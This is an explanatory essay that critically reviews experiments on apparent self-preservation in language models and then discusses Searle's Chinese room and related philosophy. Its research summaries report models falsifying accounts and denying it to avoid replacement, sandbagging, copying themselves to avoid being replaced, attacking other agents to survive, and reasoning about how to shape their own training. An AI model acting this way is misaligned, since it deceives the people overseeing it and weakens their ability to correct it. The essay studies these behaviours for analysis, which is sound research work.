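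Gaining internet access to cheat on a task is a fair example of an instrumental goal. A model's interest in its own mortality could have other causes. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) suggests that the character a model adopts, or the habits that training rewards, could lead it to seek power without calculating that power would help. Taylor worries that such a model might be skilled at hacking but bad at judging whether a larger plan could work, and so might take dangerous steps in a plan that had no chance of success.

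The two explanations predict different behaviour when the objective changes. An agent that protects itself only to achieve its goal should stop doing so once an equally good replacement is ready to finish the job, or once shutting down earns full credit. If it still resists when shutdown would not hinder its task, Omohundro's argument does not explain the resistance, and a character or habit picked up in training is the more likely cause.

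## Experiments that report a survival instinct in language models

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models into a small simulated world and, in most trials, gave them no task. The agents gathered food and had offspring, and some of them killed each other. The researchers present the killings as the first empirical evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in language model agents. If they are right, Omohundro's argument can't be the explanation, because an agent without a task has no goal that requires it to keep running.

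### A world with food and death

The simulation follows Sugarscape, a 1996 model by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which agents with simple fixed rules compete for sugar on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami used a 30-by-30 grid and let a language model choose each agent's actions. Every agent has a stock of energy. Moving one square uses 2 units, staying put uses 1 and reproducing uses 150, while stepping onto a food source adds 50. An agent that runs out of energy disappears from the simulation. Each turn, the software prompts the model for the agent's next action, giving it a description of the agent's energy and surroundings and the model's own notes on the last three turns.

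No sentence told the agents to stay alive, and Masumori and Ikegami say that the agents had no survival objective. But the researchers wrote "you die and are removed from the world" into the instructions and gave the agents the options to reproduce and to "attack and kill" others for their energy. The text for each turn includes the agent's age in "steps survived" and a list of its descendants, and it ends with a request for the agent's "thoughts and feelings".

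A model given these rules without a goal has to infer what their writer wants. Most people would guess that the goal is to stay alive, as it is in nearly all games with food and death. The models also added details that suit a story about living things. One sample reply mentions "colony sustainability", although the researchers' instructions never refer to a colony.

Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements with a random walk and found that the agents travelled further, but they report no random baseline for reproduction, which their claims about it need. In one experiment, using only the small model GPT-4o-mini, they switched off attacks and sharing, and the population grew exponentially over 200 turns. They take this to suggest "intrinsic reproductive drives". But the agents had only six actions to choose from, which were four moves, staying put and reproducing. A program that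 picked at random would choose to reproduce one turn in six, so it would typically reproduce soon after reaching the minimum of 150 units. Most of the agents also reproduced near that minimum.

They also found that the variance in agents' energy at reproduction rose roughly as the average to the power 1.8. Ecologists call this pattern Taylor's law and find it in counts of animals and plants. It is weak evidence of anything biological, because the same law appears in data unrelated to life, including counts of prime numbers.

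### Two agents and no food

In the test that produced the headline result, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere on the grid. An agent that stood still would last about 20 turns. An agent that killed the other at once could gain up to 20 more units and last about twice as long. The agents had no way of knowing that no food would ever arrive, and in many trials they searched together until both ran out of energy.

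The researchers ran the test with their default prompt and again with one extra sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table gives the percentage of trials in which an agent attacked or shared energy.

| Model | Attacks, default | Attacks, "game" | Sharing, default | Sharing, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
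| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o sometimes generated messages describing its next action. One message to the other agent read: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per cell. The standard deviations confirm this. With the game sentence, for example, GPT-4o shared 0.5 times per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 1.22, which matches five trials without sharing and one in which an agent shared three times.

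GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. Suppose the sentence made no difference, and six of the twelve trials were going to include an attack anyway. Dividing the trials at random into two groups of six would then split the attacks 5 to 1 or more unevenly 74 times in 924, or about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided *p* = 0.08). Researchers conventionally require a *p*-value below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady 50% is even less informative, because three attacks in six trials are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 88%.

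The evidence is stronger when the three models that attacked at least once are pooled. They attacked in 11 of 18 trials under the default prompt and in 4 of 18 with the game sentence (*p* ≈ 0.04). The sentence probably had an effect, but these trials can't show how large it was or which models it affected.

Some of the paper's broader statements don't match the table. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models behave more aggressively, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter of the two Gemini models, attacked in half of its default trials. They also reverse Flash's result, writing that it gave up aggression only under the default prompt.

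### What the game sentence changed

Masumori and Ikegami reason that if GPT-4o had attacked as a strategy for winning a game, calling the setting a game should not have made it stop. They therefore suggest that its aggression "may reflect genuine survival instincts rather than strategic game-playing," while other models may treat the scenario as a strategic game. By this reasoning, a fall in attacks suggests instinct and an unchanged rate suggests game-playing, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against an instinct.

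A critic of survival language would attribute the same fall in attacks to wording, since one sentence removed most of GPT-4o's attacks while the rules and energy costs stayed the same. A hungry animal does not lose its appetite because somebody describes its cage differently. A system that continues text might well react to the wording, because "you die" suits a more desperate story than "you are a player" does.

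The critic's reading is simpler, but the experiment does not establish it. The extra sentence also changes what the agent stands to lose, because a player normally survives losing a piece. An agent that did fear death might be less afraid if it learned that it would lose only a piece. A fairer test would tell the agent that the setting is a game and that the operator will delete any player whose energy runs out.

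To check the effect of their wording, the researchers replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" in preliminary runs, and they report comparable behaviour. This counts against the simplest version of the critique, that the word "kill" put the idea into the model's output. However, they give no figures for the check and mention no similar test of "you die" or of the request for feelings.

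A later result shows that one sentence about the setting can change a model's behaviour a great deal even when survival is not involved, so an effect of that size does not require a survival motive. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two of Anthropic's models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, as peralice stresses, and it may not carry over to GPT-4o, since peralice thinks Fable 5.2 is the first model to react this way.

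### Treasure behind poison

In the other experiment, the researchers did give each agent a task, which was to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In one version the way was safe. In the other, the researchers told the agent in the prompt that it would have to cross a poison area and would "die soon" if it stepped on poison. They measured compliance, the percentage of trials in which the agent carried on with the task, and progress, the average distance it moved north. They also counted hesitations, meaning sideways or backward moves and pauses near the poison.

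| Model | Compliance, safe | Compliance, poison | Progress, safe | Progress, poison | Hesitations, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 33.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 12.7 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
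| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 83.3 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

Four models complied only a third of the time when the route was lethal, and three complied every time. One of the four, GPT-4o-mini, is a poor example of the effect because it succeeded in only half of the safe trials. The other three fell from 18 successes in 18 trials to 6 in 18, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

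The drop is real, but it may not reflect self-preservation. An agent that believes the warning may refuse because it cares about its life or because it expects to die before it can collect the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure would have the second reason too. Even the models that always complied got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, which would fit agents dying partway. The researchers could separate the two reasons by letting the poison act only after the agent has delivered the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure would then go ahead.

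Masumori and Ikegami say that models such as GPT-4.1 complied because their pursuit of the goal overrode a self-preservation instinct. A simpler explanation is that those models had no such instinct. GPT-4.1 could play the game well, since it collected nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 turns when it was alone with plenty of food. Yet it neither attacked nor shared when food ran out, and it went into poison every time the researchers sent it there. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that every model made survival-oriented decisions, unless gathering food alone counts as survival-oriented.

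The researchers' view of the cause is closer to their critics' than the word "instinct" suggests. They think the models picked up survival reasoning from human writing, where it is common, and they leave open whether the behaviour is "genuine goal formation or sophisticated pattern matching".

### Threatening to replace a financial agent

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) started from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which treats bodily needs such as food as more basic than ethical ones. They asked whether language models under threat also abandon ethics to save themselves. In their case study, a model prepared a company's accounts. They told it in the prompt that the board would replace it if the company made losses year after year, and added a "secret" note that nobody was watching what it did to the raw data. The company made money in the first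 two years and lost money in the next three.

The researchers ran four models five times each. All 40 reports for the two profitable years were correct. By the third year of losses, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each reported a false profit in four runs out of five, and Qwen3-235B in two. The models often rewrote the underlying figures as well. When the researchers asked afterwards, all but GLM-4.5 denied changing anything. Gemini's reasoning cited the threat: "I had to, or I would have been decommissioned."

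This is better evidence than the grid world, because the models falsified files in a realistic job and cited the threat as their reason. But the study has no version in which the company loses money and the agent's position is safe, so we can't tell how many of the false reports came from the threat and how many from a tendency to give a board good news. The researchers also told the models that they would lose the job if they didn't do it fairly. GLM-4.5 then stopped faking reports, but Gemini faked them in all five runs, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep a job that now depended on honesty.

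### Asking for inner thoughts

The second part of the study is a benchmark of 1,000 short scenarios, one for each combination of 20 fields of work, 10 roles and 5 crises. In each, an AI system can obey the law and face shutdown, or break it and keep running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the scenarios to the researchers' specification, which tilted the choice toward breaking the law. Every scenario had to say that the system had greatly benefited society. The illegal option had to be nearly impossible to detect, and the text could not mention any bad outcome it might have.

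The researchers then asked each model to give its "superficial thoughts", for users to see, and its "true inner thoughts that will not be known by anyone", and to make a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose the illegal option in 0.9% of its superficial answers and 92.7% of its inner ones. Grok-4 chose it in 2.7% and 68.2%. Lu and colleagues conclude that many models hide risky intentions behind harmless answers.

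Asking a model for both a public thought and a secret one invites it to make the two differ. In one of the study's examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 plans its reply: "For inner thoughts, I might be tempted by Choice 2 to survive." This looks more like inventing a character's secret thoughts than revealing its own. The request did not produce this contrast in every model. Claude Opus 4.1 chose the illegal option in only 2.9% of its inner answers, though it refused to answer almost a third of the time, and one Qwen3 model was riskier in public (25.3%) than in private (1.3%).

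The researchers also asked three small models for a single plain choice. In a further run, they added at the end of the scenario that the mission mattered most and that the model would be a "useless entity" after a shutdown. The table shows the percentage of illegal choices.

| Model | Superficial answer | Inner answer | Single choice | Single choice with added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 25.8 | 8.2 | 46.4 |
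| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3 | 45.9 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.1 | 14.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |

Each of these models chose the illegal option less than half as often when the researchers asked only once. Llama's rate fell from 45.9% to 4.1%, so most of its "hidden" misbehaviour appeared only when the researchers asked for hidden thoughts. Lu and colleagues do not report the single-choice rate for GPT-5-Chat or the other large models with the most dramatic results.

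They tested whether offering an illegal option had prompted the models to suggest misconduct. They removed both options from 50 scenarios and asked five models what they would do. An automated judge found risky behaviour in 70% to 94% of the cases. The models can therefore come up with misconduct by themselves, but the prompt still asked for superficial and inner thoughts, and the judge was instructed to flag a case if either was harmful.

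The experiment that best separates the effect of wording from other causes keeps the prompt the same and changes the model's internal activity. The researchers told the three small models to act in a self-preserving way and, separately, to do the opposite. They used the answers to identify a pattern of internal activity that goes with self-preservation. Adding twice this pattern while Qwen3-8B was answering raised its rate of illegal choices from 8.8% to 29.2%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 3.1%. The other two models' rates moved in the same direction, but by about a percentage point.

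So, at least for Qwen3-8B, both the prompt and something inside the network affect how often the model selects self-preservation. But the researchers found the internal pattern by asking for a self-preserving character, so it may be what the network uses to write such a character. They say they do not mean to show that models have a personality.

### A residue of human text

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (September 2025) set out to show that models' talk of survival comes from their training text. They announced a shutdown to 12 models in three ways, with ten trials of each. The default version was a neutral statement. The extended version added a fictional history of the model's reasoning before the statement, and the constrained version began by stating that the model has no self, goals or continuity. Software scored the replies for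 protests, bargaining, emotional appeals and first-person reasons to keep running.

Ten of the 12 models used more of this language after the fictional history, with the largest increases in Qwen3-32b and GPT-OSS-120b. The disclaimer reduced it in most models. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a language model has to continue any text coherently, and that a longer lead-in makes pleading a more natural continuation because people facing death in books and films often plead. They think the danger is that the model can sound as if it "wants to live", not that it actually does.

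This fits the results well, but a long fictional history adds both length and content. An equally long history about something else, such as planning a holiday, would show which of them matters. The disclaimer is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a real, trained tendency to resist shutdown might still stop mentioning shutdown when told that it has no self. Ackermann and Emanuilov measured only what the models said about shutdown, not how they acted.

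They and the Tokyo researchers both trace the behaviour to human writing, but one group calls that writing a source of survival instincts and the other calls it a source of hallucinations. The label matters less once a model has tools. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people fall for the illusion of a self-preservation instinct because these systems use language so well, but she also warned that a model with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it was only role-playing.

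### Hinton's chatbot and its instructions

Hinton's story about a chatbot that copied itself to another server leaves out what researchers had told the chatbot. Quanta Magazine traced the story to transcripts from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. In Apollo's test, researchers gave the chatbot a long-term environmental goal and insistently told it to put that goal above everything else. They then gave it a company message saying that a different system would replace it because the company no longer shared the goal. The message also made it fairly obvious how the chatbot could copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's published account of Claude 4, so he may have had another test in mind.

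According to Quanta Magazine, the chatbot did not care about being shut down until a human told it to care. This is slightly inaccurate, because the researchers told it to care about the environmental goal. If its replacement was going to drop that goal, copying itself was a sensible way to preserve the goal and a fair example of an instrumental goal. The missing instructions therefore undermine Hinton's comparison with human survival, but they fit his argument about subgoals quite well.

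How strongly researchers word a goal affects how a model behaves. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that goals in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, significantly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved. In some tests, GPT-5 deliberately performed badly to avoid losing capabilities that it could use for a long-term goal. Losing a capability is not death, and the simplest explanation for GPT-5's behaviour is that it was trying to follow its instructions.

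### Reasoning about training without a prompt

While reading transcripts of standard tests, two Apollo researchers noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its own actions might shape later models (Højmark and Newman, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, October 2026). For instance, it would consider that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more common later, and it took this into account in deciding what to do. The wording of a prompt explains this behaviour less well, because the researchers had not tried to elicit it, the test environments did not mention training or future models, and nobody had told GLM-5.3 that it could die or asked about its feelings.

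They call this update-aware reasoning, and they worry that a model could use it to fake good behaviour. A model with bad goals might behave well during training so that training doesn't change those goals, and pursue them afterwards. In the examples they found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted.

OpenAI has since reported the same kind of reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored outputs. The model sometimes avoided an action that training might reinforce, and sometimes considered what training might reinforce but went ahead anyway. It also asked for some of its outputs to be excluded from training, or for a negative reward.

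It would be strange for a system with a survival instinct to ask for a negative reward. This reasoning might preserve a way of behaving, which is closest to the character among the four things that "chatbot" can refer to. It doesn't protect a process, which ends when the test ends, or a file of weights, which training is about to change anyway.

Højmark and Newman think the habit most likely grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. Metagaming is reasoning about the test itself, such as who set it and what will earn a high score. A model that regularly works out what graders want is close to working out how their grades will change it. OpenAI had already observed metagaming by the end of training to improve a model's capabilities, and it was so elaborate that its researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

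Defenders of the residue account could reply that models were trained on the many texts people have written about AI systems that scheme during training. That may be part of the explanation, but it would mean that the model learned the behavior and now shows it in ordinary settings, so removing dramatic words from the prompt would not remove it. The evidence so far consists of reasoning that researchers found in transcripts, and a model's written reasoning does not always match what determines its actions.

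### Telling the explanations apart

These experiments leave four possible explanations for behaviour that looks like self-preservation, and more than one can apply to the same case. The chatbot in the Apollo test, for example, had an instrumental reason to copy itself as well as insistent instructions. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to change one thing at a time and run many more than six trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attacks from 50% to 30%, they would need about 90 trials with each prompt.

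Researchers could test the effect of wording in the grid world by keeping every rule and changing the vocabulary. "You die" could become "your counter reaches zero and you get no more turns", and "attack and kill" could become "move another agent's units to your own counter and end its turns". To test the effect of instructions, they could add an explicit goal, such as mapping the grid, or tell the agents that it makes no difference to anyone how long they last. To test for a learned disposition, they need access to the model at several stages of its training, which Højmark and Newman also ask for.

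| Explanation | Proposed cause | Control experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Words such as "die" and "feelings" call for a survival story | Keep the rules and the stakes, and describe them in neutral terms | The behaviour mostly disappears |
| Instructions | The prompt gives a goal to pursue at any cost, or leads the model to infer that it should stay alive | Keep the threat, and weaken the goal or say that lasting longer does not matter | The behaviour falls as the goal weakens |
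| Instrumental goal | The agent can't finish its task if it stops | Keep the task and the threat, and have an equally good replacement ready to take over | The agent stops resisting |
| Learned disposition | Training has produced a habit or character that protects itself or its way of behaving | Use neutral wording and a task that shutdown would not hinder, and compare copies of the model from before and after each stage of training | The behaviour persists, and first appears after a particular stage |

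## The argument that programs only manipulate symbols

In each of these explanations, a language model responds to words such as "die" and "replace". Many critics hold that a computer responds only to the form of such words, not their meaning. Their best-known argument began with a program that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale University wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a badly burnt one and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story doesn't say so, and some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

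Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used the Chinese room to answer the claim that a computer can understand language by running a program. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, which they call "questions". The rules tell Searle which symbols to pass back, based only on the symbols' shapes. The people outside call these "answers", and eventually they can't tell them from a native speaker's. Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that Searle lacks, so he concludes that it understands nothing either.

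Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in numbered steps. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. Programs are purely syntactic. They consist of rules for rearranging symbols by their form.
2. Minds have semantics. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.

Conclusion: running a program is not enough, by itself, to give anything a mind.

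Searle uses the room to support the third premise. He adds that if he got bored and treated the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while somebody at the window treated them as stock-market predictions, the rules would work as before. Nothing in the rules makes one reading right, just as nothing in the rule for joining strokes made the strokes stand for sheep.

Searle argues only that running the right program is not sufficient for thinking, whatever hardware it runs on. He accepts that some machines think, because he counts human beings as biological machines, and he leaves open whether engineers could build a thinking machine out of silicon. Like Pattee and Sober, he distinguishes simulating a process from carrying it out, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of thinking to think.

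Schank's program followed rules that people had written, whereas a language model does arithmetic with weights learned in training. Searle extended his argument to neural networks by imagining a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who each do the work of one part of a network, and pointed out that one person could do all the same calculations in sequence. Producing one token with Llama 3 70B takes roughly two arithmetical operations per weight, so a person doing one operation a second would need about 4,400 years. It is hard to trust anyone's intuition about what would be going on in the room over that time, but the steps would still be formal, so if the argument works against Schank's program, it also works against a chatbot.

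### One gate, two functions

Searle (1990) presented a separate argument in his address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, one he thought he should have seen ten years earlier. In the Chinese room argument, he had assumed that a computer contains symbols and asked where their meaning could come from. He now argued that the symbols aren't a physical feature of the machine, whose voltages count as 0s and 1s only because people treat them that way.

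Some two-input logic gates produce a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. An engineer can read a high voltage as 1 or as 0.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading high as 1 | Reading low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

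The gate computes AND on the first reading, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. It computes OR on the second, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. The wiring and voltages are the same in both cases.

In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir use the mirror image of this gate, but with three voltage bands, so an engineer also has to decide which bands to group together. If only 7 to 10 volts counts as high, the output is high when exactly one input is. If 4 to 10 volts counts as high, the output is high when at least one input is. The engineer's choice therefore changes how the outputs depend on the inputs, as well as how they are labelled.

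Searle concluded from such cases that if a computer is anything to which people can assign 0s and 1s, then everything is a computer. A carburettor has to mix fuel and air, so nobody could make one out of pigeons, but the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested that trained pigeons could carry out a computation by pecking. Searle argued that the molecules in the wall behind him move in so many ways that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time, and that the wall is therefore running WordStar by the textbook definition.

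Searle aimed this argument at theories of the brain, which, unlike an office computer, has no outside user to assign the 0s and 1s. The argument also counts against the claim that programs only manipulate symbols. If Searle is right, a computer considered apart from its users doesn't manipulate symbols at all, but has voltages that cause other voltages. Calling it "syntactic" would then describe only how people use it, and finding out what it can do would require studying how those voltages affect one another.

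### Whether a calculator adds

The philosopher Fred Dretske applied the same idea to arithmetic in a 1985 address, *Machines and the Mental*. He claimed that computers do not add, and that people use them to add. A calculator turns a pattern of key presses into a pattern on a display, and a person interprets both patterns as numbers.

Dretske had a reason to deny computers even the ability to add. He warned that if a computer could really add, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached" and might eventually come down (quoted in Hauser and Rapaport, 2005, *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*). Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, held that symbols are information only if they are relevant to the thing that manipulates them. For example, a sum matters to a shopper who is short of money, but not to the calculator.

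Ellerman (1995), in *The Semantics Differentiation of Minds and Machines*, illustrates the claim that programs only manipulate symbols with a simple machine that finds a row of 1s on a tape and prints another 1 at the end. If the length of the row stands for a number, the machine adds one to it. Suppose a user then swaps two readings, so that the row for 3 now stands for 7 and vice versa. Given the row for 2, the machine still prints the row that used to stand for 3, but the user now reads it as 7, so the machine computes a different function under the new reading. Ellerman concludes that the machine by itself computes neither function.

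People have made practical use of this freedom with slide rules. Sliding one scale along another adds two lengths, but because the markings are logarithmic, the user reads the result as the product of two numbers.

Others think that adding requires less. *Interpretational Semantics*, by the philosopher Robert Cummins, holds that to add is to be described by the plus function, and a calculator plainly is. Hauser points out that if a calculator follows a procedure that would count as calculating if he did it by hand, it is odd to say that the calculator isn't calculating. Rapaport answers that calculators think in a weak and unexciting sense but not in a strong one.

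Much of this dispute is about the verb "add". Everyone agrees that the calculator displays "12" after someone presses 7, +, 5 and =. When Dretske says that computers don't add, his point is that "12" means nothing to the calculator. That may well be true, but his wording is misleading, because a listener could take it as a prediction that the answer will be wrong.

### Jaeger's small world

Jaeger says that algorithms and the environments they run in are "purely syntactic constructs". Jaeger supports this by arguing that algorithms, unlike organisms, lack intrinsic goals, and that the two also differ in how their symbols relate to matter and in what kind of problem they face.

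A cell reads its genes using enzymes, which it makes by reading genes. A gene's effect also depends on the physical state of the whole cell, because a protein folds properly only in the right chemical conditions. Engineers instead keep a computer's software and hardware as separate as they can, so that one machine can run many programs. A program in a robot interacts with the world only through sensors, motors and conversion rules that somebody else supplied. Jaeger concludes that the algorithm itself still operates only on symbols.

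Jaeger takes the other contrast from the statistician Leonard Savage, who distinguished small worlds from large ones. In a small world, every problem has a definite starting point, a definite target and a fixed set of possible moves between them. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and they first have to work out what matters. Even a bacterium does this when it tells food from poison. According to Jaeger, an algorithm never has to work out what matters, because everything in its world is already defined and nothing in it matters to the algorithm.

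The point about hardware proves less than Jaeger needs. Engineers can move a program from machine to machine, but a running process steers one particular car and responds to that car's cameras, even if another car could run the same software. A connection can also carry information even if somebody else built it. Engineers design the microphone and the signal coding of a cochlear implant, and deaf people hear speech through it. Jaeger could reply that those people already have minds that can make sense of the signal, but that objection is about what receives the signal and no longer depends on the separation of software from hardware.

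The claim about small worlds conflates two levels of description, a language model's arithmetic and the task it is working on. The arithmetic is completely defined for every input, but a model can use it to work on poorly defined tasks, and often does. For example, the request "make this letter sound less angry" has no definite target and no list of permitted moves.

### Whether the whole room understands

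The most common reply to the Chinese room is that even if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system does, including the rule book and the stock of symbols. On this view, Searle is only one component, like a single neuron in a brain. When Searle asked one supporter whether the room therefore understood Chinese, the supporter said yes.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then contain nothing that isn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so neither would the system. Supporters can say that he would contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thinks the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that the story is about hamburgers and the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

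Searle's answer that he could memorise the whole program and still not understand Chinese relies on a bad inference. A laptop can run an emulator, a program that imitates an old games console. Everything in the imitation console is in the laptop, yet the console can freeze while the laptop works normally. What is true of a system needn't be true of another system running inside it, or vice versa. So Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that no system running inside him understands it.

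The possibility that Searle's Chinese room contains a second understander, besides the person following the rules, doesn't show that it does. Searle asks what reason there is to believe in one apart from the correct answers, since the dispute is about whether correct answers are enough. He adds that a stomach also processes information under some description, and nobody credits it with understanding. The comparison is weak because stomachs don't answer questions, but his request for a reason is fair.

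The remaining dispute is over the third premise. By 1990 Searle was calling it a logical truth and admitting that he hadn't spent much time arguing for it. The Chinese room thought experiment gives readers who don't find the premise obvious little reason to accept it, because it shows only that one part of the system lacks understanding.

### Cameras, arms and Helen Keller

Another reply is that the room lacks contact with the things its symbols are about. If engineers put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, hamburgers could trigger its symbol for hamburger, and the robot could pick one up.

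Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and sees only more squiggles. He adds that people who make this reply give up the original claim, since they accept that a program needs something besides symbols. He concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person, we couldn't resist crediting it with a mind, at least until we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour.

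The argument from the man's ignorance is as weak for the robot as it was for the room, since he is again only a component. The robot also weakens the example of the bored man's chess game, because contact with the world gives an observer a reason to prefer some readings of the symbols to others. Someone could still read the symbols as chess moves, but taking one symbol to stand for hamburgers would help predict what happens when a hamburger appears in front of the camera, and the chess reading would not.

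Ellerman objects that causal links between symbols and the world supply causes, not meanings. A fuel gauge that points to "Empty" means that the tank is empty, even when the cause is a broken wire. If a signal simply meant whatever caused it, no gauge could ever be wrong. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the reply, which needs to explain what a signal is supposed to indicate. The manufacturer decides this for a fuel gauge. Dretske thought that present computers lacked causal links, and that a machine needs some symbols that really are signs of what they stand for.

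Hauser doubts that the links have to be so direct. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, wrote books using words for things she couldn't see or hear, and it would be absurd to say those words meant nothing to her. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, because nobody perceives them. If using "2" to count pairs of events is enough to give it meaning, the "2" in a calculator that counts key presses may have meaning too. Like Keller, a chatbot that learned "red" from text uses a word for something it can't see, but Keller could touch, taste and smell, so her case doesn't show that a system could do without perception altogether.

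### Enough syntax

Rapaport denies the third premise. In a 2017 article in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers*, he begins by quoting Searle's question whether anyone is willing to say "straight out" that syntax is the same as semantics, and answers that he is.

The argument depends on two definitions. Syntax is the study of the marks in one system and the relations among them, and semantics is the study of relations between two systems, the marks and whatever they stand for. If the two systems become parts of a larger one, the relations between them fall within a single system and are syntactic by definition. Something like this plausibly happens in a person. The word "dog" in someone's head connects to memories, also in the head, of how dogs look and sound. A computer that linked its word for dogs to stored images of dogs would have the same kind of relations.

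Ellerman answers that a model of a relation isn't the relation itself. Logicians can describe in set theory how a sentence relates to the things that make it true, but the result is more formulas, which somebody still has to interpret. Rapaport could reply that people are in the same position, since we usually have to use more words to explain what a word means.

Rapaport's definition of syntax is also much wider than Searle's. Searle meant rules that refer only to form and could apply in any material, while Rapaport includes any objects that have properties and stand in relations, so brains and the world itself have syntax. It would be surprising if syntax in Rapaport's sense were not enough for meaning, because there is little else for meaning to be made of. Rapaport gives a good account of how a system could connect its symbols without a person looking on, but he doesn't explain why the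 whole network should be about dogs rather than something else with the same structure, and he seems to need the robot's camera to explain that.

### Rocks, walls and running programs

In 1988, before the claim that a wall runs WordStar, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a more careful argument of the same kind. He argued that any ordinary object goes through the states of any simple automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states. For example, a rock can be matched to a machine that alternates between state A and state B each minute from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can label its conditions during the first minute A, those during the second B, and so on. Under these labels, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine would.

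Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that the labels match only one run, while a program also determines what would have happened if the input had been different. WordStar shows an "x" if the user presses X and a "y" if the user presses Y. Someone could label the molecules of a wall afterwards to match one afternoon's typing, but the labels would be wrong if the user had typed anything else. To run a program, an object's parts must be connected so that they would respond correctly to every input the program covers.

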